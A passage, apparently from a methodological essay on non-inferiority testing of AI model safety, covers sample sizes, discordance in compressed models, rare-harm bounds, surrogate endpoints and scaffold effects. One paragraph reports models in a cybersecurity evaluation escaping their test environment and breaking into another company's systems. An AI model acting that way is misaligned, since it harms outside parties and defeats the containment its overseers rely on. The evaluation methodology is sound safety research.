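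n = ((z_α + z_power) × √p_d / M)²

M is the margin, and the two z values come from the normal distribution. z_α is 1.645 for a one-sided error rate of 5%, and z_power is 0.842 for a power of 80%.

Singh's main example compares two compressed copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model, made by the methods GPTQ and AWQ, on 1,000 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Their accuracies differ by only 0.58 points. But 9.12% of the problems go from right to wrong between the first copy and the second, and 8.54% go from wrong to right, so the discordance rate is 17.66%. With a margin of 2 points, the formula gives

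n = (2.487 × √0.1766 / 0.02)² = 2,730,

nearly three times the number of problems in the test. Singh notes that this is the most extreme of eight such comparisons.

Singh presents the formula as the sample size for an equivalence test (TOST) with 80% power, but 80% is the power of each of its two one-sided tests. An appendix justifies the one-sided value of z_α because each test runs at 5%, but the power calculation must also account for both tests. With no true difference, one test fails 20% of the time because the estimate is too high, and the other fails 20% of the time because it is too low. The equivalence test fails in either case, so its power is only 60%. To reach 80%, each test may fail only 10% of the time, which raises z_power to 1.282 and the requirement to about 3,780 problems.

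For a one-sided non-inferiority test, 2,730 is the correct number of items. Hong and colleagues derive a more general formula for this test. In the notation used here, it is n = (z_α + z_power)² × V / (M − d)², where V is the variance of the paired difference and d is the true increase. When d is zero, V equals the discordance rate and the two formulas give the same n.

In the general version, the number of problems needed depends heavily on the assumed true difference. If one GSM8K copy were really 0.5 points worse than the other, the test would need about 4,850 problems, and if it were 1 point worse, about 10,900. If it were 0.5 points better, about 1,750 would be enough. A developer who expects the candidate to be slightly riskier but within the margin should plan for that difference, because a test sized for no difference would probably fail to show non-inferiority.

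With the 1,000 problems actually used, the 90% interval for a single comparison at this discordance rate extends about 2.2 points on either side of the estimate. That is more than the 2-point margin, so the copies could not pass an equivalence test even if their scores were identical. A non-inferiority test would have about 44% power.

A stricter error rate also requires more test items. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a machine-learning paper with a preregistered margin of 2 points, uses the one-sided 2.5% level that drug regulators prefer. At that level, the GSM8K comparison would need about 3,470 problems, 27% more than at 5%.

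### What compressed copies reveal about discordance

The formula requires a discordance rate before the test is run. To find typical values, Singh collected public item-by-item results for 1,707 pairings of a compressed model and a task, with models from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. The median discordance rate was 12.0%, more than five times the median net change in accuracy of 2.2 points. In 145 pairings the compressed model scored exactly the same as the original, but in 128 of these some answers had changed between right and wrong.

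The fivefold ratio is easy to over-interpret because it depends on how many questions each task has. With 110 questions and a discordance rate of 12%, two models of equal true accuracy would typically differ by about 2.2 points through chance alone, so the ratio would also be about five. Many of the tasks were small. With larger tasks, the chance differences would shrink and the ratio would rise, even if the models behaved the same way. The discordance rate is therefore more useful than the ratio for planning a test.

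The share of questions on which a compressed model and its original score differently varies a good deal. The median was 13.7% for compressed copies that volunteers made of models from 2023 and 4.8% for more recent copies from a commercial vendor. The share also doesn't track the difficulty of the task. At a margin of 2 points, the typical compressed model needs 2,164 questions on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but only 749 on GPQA, which is harder, because compression changes fewer scores on GPQA. Across all the comparisons, an analysis that didn't match the two models' answers question by question would need about four times as many questions.

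Most of the existing evaluations were inconclusive. In about 69% of the older cases and 78% of the newer ones, the data neither established equivalence within 2 points nor showed a significant difference.

Singh also audited claims from research papers, model cards and vendors' documentation that a compressed model is as good as its original. Of the 16 claims that met the inclusion rule, none had a margin fixed in advance. Ten relied on words such as "negligible", and the other six cited a number that was a result of the evaluation. None of the sources released item-by-item results for the relevant tasks, so an outsider could not run the paired test.

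Sample size was a much smaller problem. Five claims gave too little information to assess, but ten of the remaining eleven had enough items for a margin of 2 points, and even for a margin of 1. They would still have enough after the correction for two-sided power. Singh estimated the discordance rates from the collection of public results because no source reported one. For most of these claims, the developers had probably already collected the data that a proper test needs, but they had not said what difference they would consider too large or published the scores that would let others check the claims.

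### Successive generations

A compressed copy has nearly the same weights as its original, so its answers should change mainly on items where the original was close to evenly split between answers. A new generation may have different training data, a different architecture and different training in what to refuse, so it can reverse an answer that its predecessor gave every time. Two generations should therefore disagree on more items than a model and its compressed copy, and testing them at the same margin should take more items.

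*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 questions, asking each model every question 50 times. A question counted as reliably changed between two models if their success rates differed by at least 20 points and the difference was statistically significant. Between 12% and 24% of questions changed reliably, depending on the benchmark and the pair of models. In all nine comparisons, the newer model did better on some of these questions and worse on others, and the net change was between 1.4 and 7.3 points.

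With a single run per question, which is closer to what the sample-size formula assumes, GPT-5.5 and Sol had a discordance rate of 9.4% on a knowledge benchmark and 24% on an instruction-following benchmark. The 9.4% rate is lower than that of many compressed copies. The researchers chose benchmarks on which the models were neither always right nor always wrong, which raises the rates. All of these benchmarks tested ability, and discordance on harmful prompts could be higher or lower, especially if the developer has changed the refusal training.

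In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) found that smaller open models changed reliably on 21% of 2,000 questions after a minor update (Llama 3 to 3.1) and on 28% after a generational one (Qwen 2.5 to 3). After the generational update, the typical changed question moved by 90 points, from almost always wrong to almost always right or the reverse, which rounding errors would rarely cause.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and provides a rough planning rule: for most benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference is about p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. Separate samples would give 2p(1 − p), so pairing roughly halves the number of items needed for two ordinary models. For compressed copies, it cuts the number to about a quarter. The rule predicts a discordance rate of about 23% on both of the benchmarks just mentioned. That figure is nearly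 right for instruction-following but far too high for knowledge, so a developer should measure the rate in a pilot where possible.

The table applies the formula to these rates, with a one-sided error rate of 5%, 80% power and no true difference.

| Comparison | Discordance rate | Items for non-inferiority at 2 points | Items for non-inferiority at 1 point | Items for equivalence at 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
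| Vendor's compressed copy, median | 4.8% | 742 | 2,968 | 1,028 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sol, knowledge | 9.4% | 1,453 | 5,812 | 2,013 |
| All compressed copies, median | 12.0% | 1,855 | 7,420 | 2,570 |
| GPTQ and AWQ copies, GSM8K | 17.66% | 2,730 | 10,919 | 3,781 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sol, instructions | 24% | 3,710 | 14,839 | 5,139 |

Harm rates are usually much lower than error rates on hard benchmarks, which limits how often two models can disagree. Two models that each fail on 2% of prompts can disagree on at most 4% of them. If Wang's rule holds at such low rates, the discordance rate is about 2%, and about 310 prompts would be enough for a margin of 2 points. But that margin would let the harm rate double from 2% to 4%, and rare harms require a far smaller margin.

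Kübler and colleagues suggest shortening the test by dropping items on which the models are unlikely to disagree. They ran one model ten times on a large benchmark and removed the questions whose score never changed. This cut the benchmark nearly in half and kept 86% to 89% of the questions on which altered versions of the model disagreed with the original. A developer who did this would have to rescale the margin, because halving the number of items by removing those on which the models agree doubles the difference in percentage points.

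The method is risky for comparing safety between model generations because it would remove every prompt that the reference model reliably refuses, and a candidate with weaker safeguards might comply with those prompts.

### When the outputs hardly change

Speculative decoding is a much easier case. A small "draft" model proposes the next few words and the large model accepts or rejects them, which makes the large model faster. If the large model always picks its most likely next word (a temperature of zero), strict checking should in theory leave its output unchanged. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether a badly behaved draft model could still make the output less safe.

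Under strict checking, 90.7% of 2,859 outputs matched the large model's character for character. Of the 267 that differed, only 10 received a different safety score. Under a looser acceptance rule, each pair of models had between 2 and 4 discordant items out of 953. At these rates the standard error is about 0.2 points, so a margin of 3 points is easy to meet. The speeded-up models passed 25 of 27 equivalence tests at that margin. In the other two, both versions had the same score at the top of the scale, where the textbook interval is not valid. Replacing the ordinary draft model with one trained to prefer harmful answers changed none of the 4,006 outputs in that comparison.

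The experiment is limited because its matched comparisons used small models and a temperature of zero, and because the study set one of its other criteria, a cutoff for effect size, after seeing the data. A run with a 70-billion-parameter model had no matching run without the draft, so the study could not show whether the technique had changed anything in that model. Still, a few hundred prompts can support a strong claim when theory predicts near-identical outputs and a paired test confirms the prediction, though there is no such theory for a new generation of model.

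### Prompts that are not independent

The formulas treat test items as independent, but prompts are often rewordings of the same request. For example, a developer may write 50 harmful requests and phrase each in ten ways. A model that complies with one phrasing is more likely to comply with the others, so these 500 prompts provide less information than 500 unrelated ones.

A common approximation of the effective sample size is the number of items divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items in each cluster and ρ is the correlation within clusters (in a paired comparison, the correlation of the differences D). With ten phrasings per request and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so 500 prompts provide about as much information as 135 independent ones.

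A more direct method makes the cluster the unit of analysis and requires no estimate of the correlation. The tester adds up D within each cluster, subtracts the overall average of D multiplied by the number of items in the cluster, squares the result, and sums the squares over all clusters. The square root of this sum, divided by the total number of items, is the standard error. Hong and colleagues use this kind of calculation for several measures of performance. In their simulations with strong, uniform correlation within clusters, 95% intervals that ignored the clustering contained the true value only about 20% to 45% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it about 91% to 95% of the time, and the lower figures came mostly from simulations with only 50 clusters.

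An interval that is too narrow favours the candidate, because its upper limit is too low. A developer who turns a small set of requests into thousands of variants and treats each as independent could pass almost any candidate whose estimated increase is below the margin. Developers should therefore prioritise new requests over new phrasings, unless the test is meant to cover different phrasings.

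### Running each prompt more than once

Repeated runs also produce related data, but they can make a test much more precise. Wang separates two sources of noise in a model's score. Prediction noise arises because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Data noise arises because the test contains these prompts and not others. If the tester runs every prompt K times and averages the scores for each prompt, the variance of the estimated increase is

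(data variance + prediction variance / K) / N.

In a test of 500 prompts, two models might each have a harm rate of 2% because both give harmful answers half the time to the same 20 borderline prompts and never to the rest. All the disagreement between them is then prediction noise. The standard error of the difference in their harm rates is 0.63 percentage points with one run per prompt and 0.20 with ten.

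Now suppose the reference always fails on 10 prompts and the candidate always fails on 10 different ones. The harm rates are the same, but the standard error of the difference is 0.89 points. The tester can reduce it only by adding new prompts, not by repeating the same ones.

Wang finds that prediction noise is the larger part of the total noise for most pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference is about 11 points with separate samples, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging. Repeated runs also show which changes are real. Cacioli compared single runs of Llama 3 and 3.1 with the ten-run results. The single runs missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed, and 25% of the changes they did show were noise.

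The tester must average the scores for each prompt before calculating the standard error. Ten runs of 500 prompts produce 5,000 scores, but treating them as 5,000 separate prompts would ignore the data noise, which comes from the choice of prompts. This would be acceptable only if the developer's claim covered just those 500 prompts, but claims about risk always extend to other prompts.

Compression introduces further variation that neither repeated runs nor extra prompts can capture. Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ use a sample of text to adjust the compressed weights, and Singh repeated the process with five different samples. In five of eight comparisons, the better method depended on which sample was used. A non-inferiority result therefore applies to the particular model tested. If the developer retrains or recompresses the model, even with the same procedure, the new version needs its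 own test.

### Several harms, one decision

If cyberattacks, fraud and self-harm each have their own margin, the developer needs a rule for combining the results. The strictest rule requires the candidate to pass in every category. As with an added ceiling, the developer can run each test at the usual 5% level without correction, because a candidate that is unacceptable in fraud has at most a 5% chance of passing the fraud test.

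Requiring the candidate to pass in every category greatly reduces power. Suppose there are ten categories, the candidate is exactly as risky as the reference in all of them, and each test has 80% power. If the results are independent, the candidate passes all ten tests only 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires about 98% power per test, which takes 2.2 times as many items per category. With a discordance rate of 2% and a margin of 2 points, this means about 670 prompts per category instead of 310, or 6,700 in total. Fewer are needed if the candidate is safer than the reference in most categories, or if results are positively correlated across categories.

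The developer must correct for multiple testing if it runs all ten tests and then claims non-inferiority only for the categories that passed. If the candidate were exactly at the margin in every category, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of ten independent tests would pass.

Tests that look for damage combine results across tasks differently. Kübler and colleagues pool all the items, test the largest drop on any one task, and combine the p-values of the separate tasks. They flag a model if any of these three methods gives a significant result, which can raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to as much as 15%. One compressed model in their study had lost only 0.11 points overall, and the pooled test was not significant (p = 0.21), but the test of the largest drop was (p = 0.014). Pooling can hide this kind of loss, as the broader combined outcome in the saxagliptin trial hid the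 rise in heart failure.

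## Can the test be used for rare and catastrophic harms?

The sample sizes calculated so far suit harms that appear on a few percent of test prompts. Successful help with a biological weapon should be much rarer than that. But a model that receives a million risky requests a day and answers one in 100,000 of them harmfully still produces ten harmful outputs a day, and for some kinds of harm even one is unacceptable.

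The margin therefore has to shrink with the harm rate, as a relative margin does, and this makes the test far larger.

### Fifty harmful outputs from each model

Suppose that both models have the same true harm rate p, that each answers its own random sample of prompts, and that the margin is half of p. With a one-sided error rate of 5% and 80% power, the number of trials per model is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / (p/2)², or about 49.5/p.

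The developer needs enough trials to expect about 50 harmful outputs from each model, however rare the harm is. That takes about 4,900 trials per model at a harm rate of 1%, and about 4.9 million at 0.001%.

| Harm rate of both models | Margin, in points | Trials per model, separate samples | Trials per model, same prompts, half of failures shared | Trials for a candidate with no harmful outputs to pass |
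|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 4,900 | 2,500 | 600 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 49,000 | 25,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.005 | 490,000 | 250,000 | 60,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.0005 | 4.9 million | 2.5 million | 600,000 |

The fourth column applies the paired formula to two models that share half of their failures. Pairing then halves the number of trials needed, but that number still grows tenfold each time the harm becomes ten times rarer. A stricter margin requires even more trials. To rule out a ratio of 1.3, the limit that the FDA once set for heart risk, a developer analysing the ratio on a log scale would need about 180 harmful outputs from each model. At a rate of 0.001%, that means 18 million trials per model.

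### When there are no harmful outputs at all

A test for a rare harm often finds no cases of it in either model. The textbook standard error is then zero for both models, so the confidence interval has no width, and the new model seems to pass at any margin even if each model answered only ten prompts.

A test that finds no harmful outputs can still put an upper limit on the harm rate. If a model's true harm rate is p, the probability of no harmful outputs in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% confidence limit of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 500 trials without a harmful output, the harm rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

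The 3/n limit also applies to the increase in harm rate from the reference to the candidate, because the increase can't be larger than the candidate's own rate. This holds whatever the reference's results were. A candidate with no harmful outputs in n trials therefore passes any margin above 3/n. The last column of the table shows how many trials this takes, which is fewer than the other columns require.

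A test that allows no harmful outputs is practical only for a candidate much safer than the reference. In 600,000 trials, a candidate with a true rate of 0.001% would produce six harmful outputs on average and have about one chance in 400 of producing none. A candidate with a tenth of that rate would produce none about 55% of the time.

### What a clean benchmark is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the power of eight widely used test sets, at their present size, to distinguish a model with a 1% harm rate from one with a 0.5% rate. Power ranged from 14.9% for the smallest set (250 prompts) to 59.3% for the largest (2,100 prompts). Reaching 80% would take about 3,679 prompts per model. This is fewer than the 4,900 above because the safer model's results vary less at a true rate of 0.5% than they would at 1%.

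Both ends of that range come from tests that don't measure harmful outputs. XSTest, the smallest, checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench, the largest, is a multiple-choice quiz. Kaur acknowledges this and treats the figures as reflecting only sample size. AdvBench and HarmBench, which do try to elicit harmful outputs, had power of 22.6% and 18.7%.

The same prompts can be quite informative about one model by itself. Kaur compares an elevated harm rate with a rate half as high and asks how much more probable a clean result (no harms) is at the lower rate. With 520 prompts, the probability of a clean result is 0.5% if the harm rate is 1%, and 7.4% if it is 0.5%. A clean result should therefore cut the odds of the higher rate about fourteenfold. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the probabilities are 59% and 77%, and the odds fall by only a quarter.

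Kaur also reports that, at a rate of 1%, a clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. But at that rate, both results favour the safer hypothesis. A model with a 1% harm rate should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 trials, so a model that produces one has done better than expected. A single harmful output is evidence of higher risk only when the higher of the two rates is below about 0.27%, and it is stronger evidence than a clean result only when that rate is below about 0.13%.

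For rarer harms, Kaur shows that if a developer can run at most 100,000 trials, a clean result cannot halve the odds of the higher rate once that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur calls certification infeasible below this limit, but the limit depends on the number of trials. With 10 million trials, it falls to 1.4 in 10 million. An automated grader might make that many trials practical for short answers to prompts, but hardly for tasks on which an AI agent works for hours. Halving the odds is also a weak standard. To cut them a hundredfold at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 92,000 clean trials.

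All these numbers assume approximately independent trials. If a developer writes ten versions of each request and the correlation among them is only 0.1, then 100,000 prompts provide about as much information as 53,000 independent ones, and Kaur's limit rises from 1.4 to about 2.6 in 100,000. Trials are also not independent when an expert adapts each attempt to the last answer. Kaur counts such a series of attempts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts.

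One skilled attack campaign may provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a campaign breaks a risky model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. A single failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is risky by nine. It would take about 4,400 clean results from fixed prompts to do the same if the risky model failed on 0.1% of prompts and the acceptable one on 0.05%. The campaign success rates are invented, and a developer would have to measure them on models of known risk. Still, the example suggests that better attacks are a more promising way to study rare harms than longer lists of prompts.

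### Testing whether a dangerous ability is absent

For some catastrophic harms, the developer may hope to show that the model lacks the necessary ability. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) treats this as a one-sided test. The developer must reject the null hypothesis that the model succeeds at the dangerous task at or above a threshold rate, p_0. The test has no reference model, so it is a version of the absolute ceiling, applied to ability.

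With a threshold of 1% and an error rate of 5%, a model passes if it never succeeds in 299 independent attempts, or if it succeeds at most once in 473. The longer test is less likely to fail a model that is well below the threshold, because it allows one chance success. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% passes the short test 74% of the time and the long one 92%.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential test, which needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is truly absent. After each trial, the tester updates the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the results so far are under two assumed success rates. The tester stops when the ratio crosses an upper or lower limit. Checking the results after every trial would inflate the error rate of an ordinary test, but the limits of a sequential test account for the repeated checks.

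Suppose the tester wants to distinguish a success rate of 1% from one of 0.1%, and accepts a 5% chance of wrongly declaring the ability absent and a 20% chance of wrongly declaring it present. With the standard stopping limits, the tester can stop if none of the first 307 attempts succeeds. The smallest fixed-length test with at least 80% power needs 473 attempts.

The saving depends on the lower of the two rates, which the tester has to choose. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a paper on automated driving, criticises an earlier proposal for choosing this rate arbitrarily even though it strongly affects the amount of testing. In the example, raising the lower rate from 0.1% to 0.5% increases the number of clean attempts from 307 to 551. Even with a 40% saving, very rare events would still require many trials, about 2.9 million per model in the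 comparison at 0.001%.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting the absence of an ability had samples too small for the thresholds their policy claims implied. A larger sample would fix that, but it wouldn't fix a weak attempt to bring out the ability. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure may only show that the tester used a poor prompt or the wrong tools. This is why *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do. The test bounds the success rate only under the tester's own procedure, and a more skilled user could achieve a higher rate.

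### Estimating rare behaviour from fewer samples

Researchers have also tried to estimate rare behaviour without waiting for it to occur naturally. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling. They make an unsafe copy of the model by altering its internal activity while it writes, and they collect answers from the copy. They then weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it:

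estimated harm rate = (1/k) × Σ h_i × (p_i / q_i).

Here k is the number of answers, h_i is 1 if answer i is harmful and 0 otherwise, and p_i and q_i are the probabilities that the original and the copy give that answer. If the copy is 10,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as one ten-thousandth of a harmful output. With 500 samples, the method can estimate harm rates of around 1 in 10,000 for a given request. Ordinary repetition would need 10 to 20 times as many samples.

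Their experiments also show that comparing only two models' most likely answers can miss a difference in their rarer ones. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two small open models, each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only the most likely answer. After 10,000 samples per request, Llama had answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once, and Qwen 63.9%.

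The method needs access to the model's weights, which a developer has and most outside testers don't. It also needs a reliable grader, and the researchers tested it only on single exchanges with models that don't reason before answering. Its main limitation for a non-inferiority test is that importance sampling, like repeated runs, reduces prediction noise but not the data noise from the choice of requests. If the danger lies in one unusual request out of 100,000, the developer still has to include that request in the test. Rewording one request raised the estimated harm rate of another small model, Phi-4, from about one in a million to 19%.

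Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address the choice of requests. They measure the probability p that each test request produces the harmful behaviour, and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). In many cases, the highest score expected among n requests rises linearly with log n. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to predict the highest score in a much larger set of requests.

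When 900 requests were used to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That may be accurate enough to warn a developer that trouble is likely after release, but it is much too coarse for a margin that allows the candidate 1.5 times the reference's risk. Some of the error might cancel if both models faced the same requests, but these accuracy figures are for forecasts of one model's risk, not of the ratio between two models' risks.

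The forecast also assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution, that the straight line continues beyond the data, and that attackers don't adapt. Jones and colleagues checked it for increases of up to a thousandfold in the number of requests, but forecasting for billions of requests would require extrapolating much further. Adaptation is a particular problem for a new candidate, because attackers will look for requests that work on it, and the developer can't sample those before release.

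For still rarer events, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) breaks one improbable event into a chain of more likely steps. A one-in-a-billion event, for example, could be split into nine successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten. The paper estimates probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, but only for how often a very small model ranks a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next, on inputs drawn from a specified distribution. That is a much simpler problem than estimating how likely a large model is to help someone with an attack.

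Some estimators tend to overestimate rare probabilities, and Parulekar and Liu suggest that they may suit a cautious safety audit. In a non-inferiority test, overestimating the candidate's risk is cautious, but overestimating the reference's risk makes the candidate look safer by comparison. Even if the developer uses the same estimator for both models, its bias may differ between them, so the developer would need to show that the difference is small compared with the margin.

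### Using a stand-in for the catastrophe

Developers can measure something more common that they expect to predict a catastrophe, instead of estimating the probability of the catastrophe itself. Medical researchers call such a measure a surrogate endpoint. A trial may measure blood pressure instead of strokes, for example. In *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) explain that surrogates make trials shorter and smaller, but that such trials can mislead about a treatment's benefit and give too little information about its harms. This happened with the diabetes drugs, which companies had shown to lower blood sugar well before anyone knew how they affected the heart.

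The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) requires a validated surrogate to have a clear mechanism connecting it to the outcome. It also requires strong evidence from clinical data that an effect on the surrogate predicts an effect on the outcome, not just that the two are correlated.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter criterion, which *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, sets out formally. The surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Once a doctor knows a patient's blood pressure, knowing which drug the patient took should give no further information about the risk of a stroke. For AI models, the equivalent would be

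P(catastrophe | surrogate score, model) = P(catastrophe | surrogate score).

Two models with the same score would then carry the same risk, whatever else differed between them.

Scores on capability tests do not meet this criterion. The risk also depends on what a model refuses, who can use it, and whether it takes harmful actions without being asked. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that models with similar scores on two knowledge tests had different safety scores. Among models from the same organisation, the average correlation between capability and safety was −0.14 on one safety measure and +0.26 on another. These results give no reason to assume that equally capable models pose the same risk. However, the safety scores are also test results, not measurements of real harm, so the study can't show how badly capability scores would predict a catastrophe.

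Low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities are more useful for arguing that a model's risk is low than scores equal to the previous model's. If a model is far from being able to complete a dangerous task, the developer can argue that its safeguards hardly matter. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers this kind of argument good for models with low enough capabilities, but says that confidence in it should fall as results approach the danger threshold. Developers would most want to rely on a comparison with the previous model when results are near that threshold.

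Human-uplift trials are closer to the outcome. They measure how much an AI model improves people's performance on a dangerous task or a harmless substitute for it. The choice of task still matters. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI access raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found that it did not significantly raise the share who completed a laboratory workflow. A developer who used accuracy in the first study as a surrogate for laboratory completion would probably have expected a larger gain.

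These trials also have the problem of rare events that surrogates are supposed to solve. In one trial of 153 people, about 6% completed the laboratory workflow. A non-inferiority test comparing two AI models on that outcome, with a margin of 3 percentage points, would take about 775 people per model, or 1,550 in total, which is about ten times as many as the trial had. That trial was the largest listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), where other controlled studies had as few as 8 or 10 participants.

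Developers could also count milder incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into another company's systems, as the think tank CSIS recounts in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026). Incidents like this reveal a danger that a benchmark might miss. To use their frequency as a surrogate for catastrophic risk, however, the developer has to assume that the same share of them would become catastrophic with either model. A more capable model could well have fewer but worse incidents. If one in 10,000 of the reference model's incidents would become catastrophic, and one in 2,000 of the candidate's, a candidate with half as many incidents would be 2.5 times as likely to cause a catastrophe.

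For a catastrophe that has never happened, none of these measures can meet medicine's second condition, because there are no outcomes to validate them against. At best, they might resemble what the FDA calls "reasonably likely" surrogates, which have a strong rationale but too little clinical data. The FDA lets these surrogates support Accelerated Approval, but the company normally has to confirm the benefit in a later trial. When the outcome is a catastrophe, an AI developer can't safely wait until after release for that confirmation.

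Validation is more realistic for common harms. Over several releases, a developer could check whether changes in the harm rate on fraud prompts predicted changes in confirmed fraud by users. If they did, the developer could roughly interpret a margin on the test in terms of real fraud. This would be little evidence that the test predicts harm from biological weapons, where attackers face quite different obstacles.

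### Abilities the reference lacked

A comparison can fail even with plenty of data if the candidate can do something that the reference could not. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites evidence that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthesized DNA. A reference model too weak to give such guidance has a harm rate of zero on the task, whether or not its safeguards work.

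When p_R = 0, a relative margin is useless because 1.3 times zero is still zero. An absolute margin is still defined, but the increase p_C − p_R equals the candidate's own rate, so the non-inferiority test becomes the ceiling test that the comparison was meant to avoid. The reference's record of public use doesn't help either, because a year without a disaster is reassuring only about harms people could have caused with that model, and nobody could have used it to cause this one.

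The test can also miss an increase in risk because of what the grader scores. Suppose the reference tries to help with 30% of requests for a dangerous procedure, but its instructions never work. The candidate helps with 10%, and its instructions do work. If the grader scores willingness to help, the candidate passes easily, with a harm rate 20 points lower than the reference's. If the grader scores working instructions, the harm rate is 0% for the reference and 10% for the candidate. For tasks near the limit of the reference's ability, the developer therefore has to measure refusal and competence separately.

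A test limited to tasks the reference could attempt would miss any ability that only the candidate has, and the candidate could pass it without any deception. The developer has to search for new abilities before deciding what the comparison covers, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a dangerous task. A claim of non-inferiority can still hold for the older harms, but it shouldn't extend to any new ability the search finds.

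A developer can still make a comparison by choosing a different reference that already has the ability. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, compares the help Beam gives novices with the help they get from Kimi K3, another company's model. The claim is then about how much the release adds to the danger from models already available. That addition can be small even if the new model is far more dangerous than the developer's own previous one.

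## How much do prompt wording, answer format and scoring rules change the result?

Adding items to a test narrows the confidence interval by reducing sampling noise, but it does not reduce the variation that comes from using only one answer format, scaffold (software around the model that splits up tasks or supplies tools) or scoring rule. The interval therefore applies only to the conditions of that test. A test with 50,000 multiple-choice questions measures very precisely how the two models answer multiple-choice questions, but the candidate might still compare badly in free conversation, inside a scaffold, or under a different grader.

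### Shifts that cancel and shifts that don't

Some of this variation is harmless in a comparison. Write the harm rate of model m in format f as

harm rate = a + b_m + g_f + w_mf.

Here a is the overall average, b_m is the model's own departure from it, and g_f is the effect of the format on every model. The last term, w_mf, is the interaction: the extra effect of this format on this model. When the reference's rate is subtracted from the candidate's, a and g_f drop out:

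increase = (b_C − b_R) + (w_Cf − w_Rf).

Suppose the harm rates are 2% for the reference model and 3% for the candidate. If a new format adds 4 points to both, they become 6% and 7%, and the difference is still 1 point. If the format adds 4 points to the reference and 7 to the candidate, they become 6% and 10%, and the difference grows to 4 points. Testing more prompts in the old format would not have revealed this. The same applies to wording, scaffolds and scoring rules.

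Whether a shift in both models' harm rates cancels out also depends on whether the rates are compared by difference or by ratio. If a format doubles the odds of harm for both models, rates of 2% and 3% become 3.9% and 5.8%. The difference between the models nearly doubles, from 1 percentage point to 1.9, but the ratio stays at about 1.5. A relative margin would therefore give nearly the same result in both formats.

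Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how much interactions matter on nine benchmarks for AI agents, using almost 30,000 runs. They define reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between models. Leaving out a residual term, it is

V_model / (V_model + V_model×task / tasks + V_model×scaffold / scaffolds).

Adding tasks shrinks only the middle term of the denominator. On one web-browsing benchmark, an infinite number of similar tasks would raise reliability from 0.148 to 0.153, and the gain would be no more than about 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. These benchmarks measure ability. The individual estimates are rough because each benchmark was run with only two or three scaffolds, but the formula implies a limit on how far adding tasks can raise reliability, whatever the exact values are.

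A developer can avoid part of the problem by claiming that its new product, rather than the underlying model, is no riskier than the last one. When Hardy and colleagues ranked complete systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994, compared with between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models. The narrower claim about the product is therefore easier to support, provided the developer tests the product it sells.

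### Six models, four benchmarks and a margin of 2 points

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether scaffolds change safety scores by more than a margin fixed in advance. The six models, all current in February 2026, were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each answered the same items directly and through three scaffolds:

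- ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools
- a critic, in which a second copy of the model reviews the answer and the first may revise it
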